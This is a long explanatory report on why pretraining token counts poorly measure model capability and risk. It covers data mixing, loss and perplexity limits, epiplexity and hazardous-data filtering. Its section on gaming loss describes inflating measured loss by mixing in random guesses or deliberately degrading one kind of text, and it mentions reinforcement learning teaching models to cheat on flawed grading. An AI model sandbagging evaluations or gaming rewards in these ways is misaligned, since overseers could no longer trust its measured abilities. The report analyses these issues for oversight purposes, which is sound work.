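*LMEnt* (2025) has exact counts, but for much smaller models. It trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and counted the passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each test question. That count predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page did. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. A fact in 50 documents would be one of the rarer ones, though the results for Llama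 suggest that a much larger model might learn it.

The best evidence that size and frequency cause these differences comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added invented tasks to ordinary pretraining text at fixed frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simpler experiment, small models learned a little each time a rare task appeared, then lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Larger models had learned the common tasks so well that further training on them caused only small parameter updates, so the models kept more of what they had learned about the rare task until it appeared again.

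### Why varied wording helps

The number of exposures is still not enough to predict whether a model can use a fact. In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one biography per person. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. When each person instead had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

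To find out why, they tested which facts they could read from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single version of each biography, they could identify the person's employer only 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding sentences, which a question doesn't contain. When the model had been trained on five varied versions, they could identify nearly every fact as soon as it had read the person's name.

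Even a model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the single biographies, couldn't answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning set. But varied biographies of some people improved the answers about others who had only one biography, so a model can learn from one part of a corpus how to store facts from another. In the example above, having a model rewrite the 50 documents in four different ways might therefore help more than sampling the domain four times as often, even though both give 200 exposures.

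### How developers choose a mix

Developers can't afford to test many mixes at full scale. They usually train small models, or train the intended model briefly, on several mixes and extrapolate from the results. Some fit a mixing law, a formula that predicts the loss on each kind of text from the shares of all the sources, and then calculate which shares should give the lowest loss. The answer depends on which losses the developer wants to lower, so a mix that is best for code won't be best for medicine. (Developers can also set a subject's share to zero for safety.)

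Small trials can give the wrong answer because of the thresholds Gu and colleagues found. If a small model learns nothing from a specialised source, the developer may conclude that the source is useless, even though the full-size model would have learned a great deal from it.

When text on a subject is scarce, a small trial can also make a large share for that subject look better than it would in the full run, because the trial repeats the text less. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of medical text and plans a run of 10 billion tokens. Giving medicine a 20 percent share means 2 billion medical tokens, or 20 passes over the text. In a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens, the same share means only 1.25 passes. The developer can correct this by using only a sixteenth of the medical text in the trial, which brings it back to 20 passes.

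*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki et al., 2026) measured how much this correction helps. The researchers mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web pages and looked for the Wikipedia share that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, an uncorrected trial with about a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share by 85 percentage points, while the corrected trial missed it by 10. With medical abstracts instead of Wikipedia, the errors were 70 and 15 points.

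Developers can also get a good estimate by running more trials. Two uncorrected trials of different lengths, which together used 19 percent of the full run's tokens, came within 9 points on the Wikipedia mix. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction raised the single-trial estimate's error from 25 points to 55. Matching the repetition seems to matter most for larger models, where trials also save the most money.

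### Why a share can be misleading

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, built repetition into a mixing law. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 101 million to 805 million parameters, on mixtures of a scarce kind of text and a plentiful one. They calculate the effective tokens in such a mixture as

D' = (1 − h) × D + τ × T

D is the number of tokens seen, and h is the scarce text's share of them. T is the scarce text's effective token count, which levels off as the text is repeated, as in the 2023 formula. τ is the value of one of those effective tokens relative to a token from the plentiful source. The first term never levels off because the plentiful text is never repeated.

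Sedova and colleagues found that repeating scarce text is much safer when it is mixed with fresh text. Scarce text was worth repeating up to 15 or 20 times, far more than the four passes usually recommended for a whole corpus and more than the roughly five or fewer that Li, Gu and colleagues found best. One possible reason for the difference is that scarce text was at least 2.5 percent of the training tokens in Li, Gu and colleagues' study. In Sedova and colleagues' study, 50 million tokens of German were only about 0.1 percent of the longest runs for a model with 539 million parameters. Sedova and colleagues judged each mixture by its loss on the scarce text, so a good result doesn't rule out damage to the model's other skills.

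For these 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5 percent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens in total, so both models trained on the German text about 20 times. An official who compared only the shares would conclude that the smaller model had trained on five times as much German. Estimating exposure requires the share, the total number of training tokens, and the number of unique tokens in that subject.

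### The order of training data

Two models trained on the same tokens can still differ if the tokens came in a different order. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts during pretraining. The model's knowledge of each fact grew in small steps and faded unless the fact came up again. A model may therefore finish training without retaining a fact that appeared only near the beginning.

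This is one reason to save the most valuable text for the end of pretraining. Developers also usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, during training, so later text overwrites less of what the model has just learned. The DCLM team saved much of its mathematics for the end, and Kim, Chung and colleagues used their filtered web text in a late stage. Neither group trained a matching model that saw the same text early, so we can't tell how much the timing contributed to their good results.

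Allen-Zhu and Li compared adding question-and-answer data during pretraining with saving it for fine-tuning, and earlier was better in their experiment. When they mixed questions and answers covering half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. When they saved the questions for fine-tuning, it correctly answered 9.7 percent. Training on questions early seems to have taught the model to store facts in a form it could later retrieve. However, the mixture was extreme, with four question-and-answer entries for every biography.

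### When more pretraining makes the finished model worse

Post-training can undo some of what a model learned in pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that this damage can grow with the number of pretraining tokens. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same assistant-style conversations. Before fine-tuning, copies that had seen more tokens were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on general tests. The 3-trillion-token copy did only about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

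Long pretraining may make a model more fragile. Researchers trained small models on different numbers of tokens, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters. The noise raised the perplexity of the longer-trained models more. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At first, additional tokens improve the model more than they increase this damage, but eventually the damage grows faster.

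The effect seems to require very long training for the model's size. It appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens (2,500 per parameter), but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after 3 trillion (roughly 430 per parameter). Llama 3.1 8B is between the two, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the number of tokens may not be the cause. Lowering the rate this way leaves the model so sensitive that a small change to its parameters raises the loss sharply. They also found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of the model's general abilities, even when the model learned the new task equally well.

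*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changes to pretraining, including a higher peak learning rate, reduced catastrophic forgetting, though its tests included models as small as 60 million parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with different learning rates and weight decay. Stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, and the version that did best in pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning. If these papers are right, developers can avoid much of this forgetting without using fewer tokens.

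## Measuring learning directly: loss on unseen text

Repetition, filtering, synthetic text and domain mix all change what a model learns from a given number of tokens, so an outsider would need to know about each to interpret the count. Testing the trained model avoids much of that work. Most of the experiments described so far did this by measuring loss on held-out text. If half of a developer's training tokens are useless repeats, its model will have a higher loss than it could have had, whatever token count the developer publishes.

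### From loss per token to bits per byte

Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.8 nats gives a perplexity of 2.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Both numbers are averages over tokens, so they depend on the tokenizer. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of text (a byte holds one English letter) into 250 tokens, and another model's tokenizer splits the same text into 200.

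| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.8 nats | 1.0 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Total loss | 200 nats | 200 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Model A looks better by loss per token, but only because it has spread the same total error over more tokens. Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing the total by the length of the text:

bits per byte = (tokens × loss per token) / (bytes × ln 2)

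Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts nats into bits. A compression program can use a model's predictions to store text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on that text, measured in bits. With either model, the program could shrink these 1,000 bytes from 8,000 bits to about 289.

Bits-per-byte scores are comparable only when measured on the same text. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than poetry, and a Tamil letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, while an English letter takes one.

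A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity can mean choosing a less accurate one. For example, suppose two models answer ten two-option questions. The first gets eight right, always giving its chosen answer a probability of 70 percent, and its loss is 0.53. The second gets nine right with 99 percent confidence, but gives the correct answer to the last question a probability of only 0.1 percent. Its loss is 0.70, because that one confident mistake adds more to the loss than all its other answers combined.

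### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use held-out loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly put this intelligence to use. If he is right, a lower held-out loss should be a warning of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

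Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, which the company measures after pretraining, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Faisal (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

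Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about one half, but he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

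METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the published curve two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the later one.

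The size of this change is uncertain for several reasons. The curve covers only 13 models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, an uncorrected loss would make the later models look worse than they are.

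Another concern is that developers now train their models on more code, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of openly available models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. That makes the concern less serious, although he couldn't test OpenAI's models.

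The curve also doesn't show why loss fell, because a developer can lower loss with more parameters, more tokens, better text or a better training method. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish larger training runs from more efficient ones.

### Comparing one developer with another

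On the day Pachocki published his proposal, Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer makes many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so its models would appear closer to a single fixed limit than equally good OpenAI models. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer is not hard.

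They are right about the arithmetic, since converting loss per token to bits per byte needs only the length of the text and the number of tokens. But the adjustment matters a lot, because the two models in the table above predict the text equally well and their losses per token still differ by 0.2. That is almost as much as the 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the models that began to solve open mathematical problems. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is that when a company proposes a rule that favours it, competitors unfairly have to explain why the rule needs correcting.

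The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and Anthropic used its own code for the loss curve it published in December. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how high they are. Converting both to bits per byte wouldn't help, because one company's code may be easier to predict.

Developers could solve this by measuring every model's loss on the same text, but only if none of the models had trained on it. Ivanov used text published after the training data for all the models he tested had been gathered, and corrected for differences between their tokenizers. He could run this test because anyone can download the models. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the test itself or give an outsider access to the model's probabilities.

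### What happens after pretraining

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can predict how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it does not reflect reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit could push them towards a riskier kind of training.

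For the first drawback, he compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which puts general ability on a single scale. oaoage gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but by only 0.002 in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference in score to reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the models by loss would put the weaker one first. Anthropic also found that its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

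A pretraining token count has the same weakness. Measuring loss after post-training would not help much, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is striking, but it dates from when developers were first applying reinforcement learning to reasoning at scale. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has since fallen considerably. Pretraining may therefore account for more of the recent progress than it did in that earlier period.

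Ivanov estimated how much of models' improvement over a longer period was not explained by lower loss. He took 19 open models that reason before answering, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its pretraining loss and release date. Together, these explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent) therefore came from something other than lower loss.

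If the same is true of the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially if a limit meant developers could improve their models only through post-training. His result supports the case for tracking loss, which is closely related to capability, but also the objection that a limit on loss alone would still allow a great deal of progress. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with other measurements, though he has not specified them.

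### Gaming the number

Researchers normally try to make loss as low as possible. A limit would give developers a reason to make it look high, which is much easier than lowering it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable.

A less obvious trick would be to blend a model's predictions with random guesses before measuring the loss, giving the guesses a weight of 10 percent. The correct token would keep about 90 percent of its probability, and the loss would rise by up to 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score almost 0.80, although its first choice of token would stay the same every time. An evaluator with full access to the model could detect this, but would find it harder to detect that a developer had trained the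 model to be slightly worse at one particular kind of text. Developers can also change the measured loss without intending to deceive anyone, through how they set up the training or format the test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that perplexity is easy to game for this reason. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Developers can train specifically for a benchmark, whereas loss on a wide range of text reflects so many skills that it is difficult to change without affecting the model more broadly.

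The third drawback is that even developers who report honestly can keep improving their models under a limit that applies only to pretraining. They can scale up reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a high score however the model gets it, so a flaw in the grading can teach the model to cheat. Developers could also use the period of the limit to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then make a large jump in capability once it was lifted.

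Kaplan would instead track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what regulators worry about but harder to measure than loss.

### Measuring the structure in a dataset

Final loss also reflects both how much a model has learned and how unpredictable the text is. A model trained on random digits will always have a high loss because there is nothing to learn, while a model trained on one endlessly repeated sentence will soon have a loss near zero despite having learned almost nothing.

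Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure that separates the two. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and it is the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. The definition starts from the problem of describing a dataset in as few bits as possible. One way is to write a program that predicts the data and then list the corrections needed to turn its predictions into the actual data. A longer program can capture more patterns and so needs fewer corrections. Among all the programs P that run within a time limit T, the best one minimises

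length of P + expected value of log₂(1 / P(X))

Here X is the dataset and P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to it. The first term, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity. The second, the length of the corrections, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to this learner. For random digits, the best program is very short and the corrections are very long, while for the repeated sentence both are short. A large collection of prose or code needs a long program because it contains many patterns. In typical datasets, the corrections are still far longer than the program.

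The time limit matters because some patterns take too much computation to find. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator comes from a short program, but nobody without the secret starting value can distinguish it from noise in a reasonable time. The output therefore has almost no epiplexity for any realistic learner.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers use neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's parameters would greatly overestimate what it has learned, especially for a large network trained on little data, so they look at how the loss falls during training instead. In the simpler of their two methods, they take the loss on each training token just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's loss on the same token, and add up these differences over all the training tokens. On a graph, this sum is the area under the loss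 curve and above the final loss.

Suppose two models each train on a billion tokens, and both start with a loss of 10 bits per token and finish at 4. The first model's loss falls steadily throughout the run, so the area between its loss curve and its final loss is 3 billion bits. The second model's loss falls steadily to 4 over the first 10 million tokens and then stays there, so the area is 30 million bits. By this estimate, the first model learned a hundred times as much structure as the second, despite the same token count and final loss.

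This method takes little extra work, since developers already record their loss curves, but it is not rigorous. It also assumes that the loss before each update resembles the loss on unseen text, which stops being true when a model has memorised repeated data. In the more rigorous method, a teacher model trained on the real data generates text, and a new student model learns from that text. The result is the sum of the differences between their predictions at each step. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, though this isn't guaranteed.

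Their clearest experiment used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells, each on or off. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces rows that are too hard to predict, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as compute increased, and the epiplexity was high. The three datasets had the same number of tokens and came from nearly identical programs, but only the rule 54 data contained much that the models could learn.

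In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on the same chess games and varied only the order of the text, putting either the moves before the final position or the reverse. Starting with the position is harder because the model must infer the moves that led to it, whereas the position is straightforward to work out from the moves. With enough compute, the harder order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. The researchers report that this kind of order can also improve performance on different tasks. A regulator who looked only at the loss would conclude that the model trained on the harder order had learned less.

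Epiplexity also helps explain how synthetic data can be useful. The data processing inequality rules out new knowledge from rewriting alone, but it doesn't account for limits on compute. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a short learning algorithm. In principle, the rules already determine which moves are good, but a learner with limited compute can't work that out from the rules alone, so the games it plays contain structure that is new to it.

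For oversight, epiplexity is still a research idea. A dataset's epiplexity depends on the compute budget, so two developers would have to agree on a budget before they could compare datasets. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity tracks performance on later tasks and helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But they stress that it measures how much structure a dataset has, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A collection of chess games and a collection of virology papers could have the same epiplexity.

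### Average loss and a single dangerous subject

Average held-out loss can also hide large gains on a rare but dangerous subject. Suppose that one in 10,000 held-out tokens concerns methods for growing dangerous viruses, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 1.0, a very large improvement. The average loss falls by only 0.0001, a twentieth of the tiny difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3. If the test text is a company's internal code, the subject probably doesn't appear in it.

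Loss on code could still be an indirect guide, because models that are good at one kind of text tend to be good at others. Ivanov found strong correlations between his three mixtures of text, but sometimes weaker ones between individual datasets. A developer can also break the connection by changing the training data, as Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues did when their rewritten text greatly lowered the loss on code but not on ordinary web text.

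An evaluator could measure the loss separately on unpublished virology papers. This would be more informative, but most tokens in such a paper are ordinary words, so the few that specify a temperature or a strain of virus would barely affect the average. The evaluator could count only those tokens, but predicting them well would not prove that the model can use the information. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, memorised biographies but could rarely answer questions about them.

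## Removing hazardous subject matter from training data

A model can do well on average and still know little about one dangerous subject. Some developers aim for this by deleting hazardous-domain content before training. This is material that contributes to dangerous abilities, such as some virology papers or texts about cyberattacks. Such filtering is a good test of the third premise, that risk grows with the total number of tokens. If that were right, deleting a small fraction of a corpus would reduce the risk only slightly.

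### The arithmetic of a safety filter

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.01 percent, or 1 billion, are hazardous. The developer's filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous tokens (its recall) and also deletes 1 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore removes 950 million hazardous tokens and about 100 billion harmless ones.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
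|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10 trillion | 9.9 trillion |
| Hazardous tokens | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Hazardous share | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 200,000 |

The filter cuts the total token count by about 1 percent and the number of hazardous tokens by 95 percent. Without the filter, a developer would have to train on only 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of the corpus, to get down to 50 million hazardous tokens. The developer can also replace the deleted text with other harmless text, which leaves the total unchanged.

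The total also barely reflects how well the filter works. If the filter's recall were 90 percent instead of 95, 100 million hazardous tokens would remain instead of 50 million, but the filtered corpus would be only 0.0005 percent larger.

More than 99 percent of the deleted tokens are harmless, and how much their loss harms the model depends on their subject. A filter for dangerous biology makes most of its mistakes on ordinary biology. If biology made up 2 percent of this corpus and all the false positives fell there, the filter would delete half of the biology. The model could then be noticeably worse at helping a medical student, even though 99 percent of the corpus remained.

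Whether 50 million remaining tokens are harmless depends on what they contain. If the filter misses documents at random, a fact that appeared in 50 documents would remain in two or three on average, probably too few for most models to learn it. But a filter that works well in English and badly in another language could miss every document in that language about a topic, and the model might still learn the topic from those.

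### Filtering dangerous biology out of web text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the DCLM web dataset, and the last 50 billion included extra instructional and specialised text.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be misused. A program then searched the corpus, kept the roughly 92 percent of documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, and flagged the rest. The strict version of the filter deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

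Because the filtered datasets were smaller, the researchers trained models on them for slightly more than one pass. All the models were therefore trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them directly tests whether equal token counts mean equal risk.

To measure the difference, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. A model can score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

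On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, although a safeguard added in post-training lowered the score slightly more. The researchers saw no loss of general ability on 53 MMLU subjects outside the filtered area or on tests of common sense and reading.

Filtering's advantage over post-training safeguards was durability. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate tampering as models with those safeguards, though O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this resistance very large in absolute terms. Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which they quote, points out that nobody can withdraw all copies of such a model.

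The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about dangerous biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one got about half the questions right on the standard test. These models are weaker than other open models of their size and much weaker than leading commercial ones. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can keep a small model from learning a field without changing the token count, but it doesn't show whether the same filter would be enough for a model that learns much more from each document.

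### A weaker result at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples.

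Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

This effect looks much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The filter was also narrower, designed to remove harmful information but keep general chemistry and biology, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of deleting too much. The general science that the narrower filter kept may be enough to answer some of the questions.

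The experiment also gives a reason to distrust the accuracy figures that developers report for their filters. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on documents written by language models, giving equal weight to recognising harmful documents and leaving harmless ones alone. The best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1, and the second best scored 0.94. The best was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it only to recheck documents that the second best had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly raised the score on weapons questions instead of lowering it, and the second-best classifier worked better alone.

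The researchers think real web pages differ too much from the machine-written test documents. A developer could therefore report excellent accuracy for a filter that has no effect on what the model learns. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is more convincing, but requires training both.

### Filtering single tokens

O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. kept or deleted whole documents. This method is imprecise because a model can learn from a few hazardous sentences in an otherwise harmless article. Similarly, GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Deleting every page with such a phrase would have removed a lot of English text.

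In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. The models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in and aimed for a model that was bad at medicine but still good at biology.

The researchers trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens. It uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. They then tried two ways of using these marks during training. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

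With either method, the model still processes every position in the text, so the token count and the training compute calculated from it would be the same as without a filter.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with token budgets that followed the Chinchilla ratio. They expressed the damage as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model would need for the same medical loss

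For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold when whole documents were removed and more than 7,000-fold when tokens were removed. Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, the larger slowdown means that the model predicted medical text about as well as one with roughly 20 million parameters trained on 400 million tokens of unfiltered data.

The exact slowdown is uncertain because the figure of 7,000 appears to depend on extending the curve beyond any unfiltered model in the comparison. By the same rule, the largest model took less than 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The difference between the two methods is still large, and tests of the finished models confirm it. With token removal, the largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When it answered common health questions in its own words, it was correct at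 most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Biology scores dropped slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't drop.

A model trained on filtered data may not know enough about the removed subject to recognise when it should refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford tested this concern by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtering model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that the token-removal model only had to distinguish a subject it hadn't trained on from those it had. It couldn't make finer distinctions, such as between two branches of medicine, so this approach would be less useful to a developer who wanted different rules for each.

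When the researchers randomly changed some of the classifier's marks, a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. This fits the arithmetic above, where a small drop in recall doubles the hazardous text that remains. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting anything that looks even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this worked for models of up to 521 million parameters, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

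In these experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones as they grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

### Viral proteins and genomes

Models trained on biological sequences allow a cleaner experiment, because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. A developer can exclude viral sequences by label instead of using a classifier to infer what a text is about.

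In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered the training data of ESM-2-type models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens regardless of its size or the filter used. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the entries.

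Filtering all viral proteins out of the training data made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins, while changing their loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008 nats. The researchers also tested whether the models could rank mutations by their effects, by comparing their rankings with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation improved between the smallest and the largest model.

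| Type of protein | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models got only 36 percent of the benefit of greater size on viral proteins, but almost all of it on other proteins. In a third test, on predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other, the largest filtered model did 2.8 percentage points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on the rest.

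In the 650-million-parameter models, filtering out viral data had a larger effect on viral proteins at each successive checkpoint, while its effect on other proteins stayed below 0.006 nats. Training on more tokens made a model better at viral proteins mainly when the data included them.

These results come from one family of models, with one training run per model. The tests measure skill at predicting proteins, and nobody has worked out how that skill translates into the ability to cause harm.

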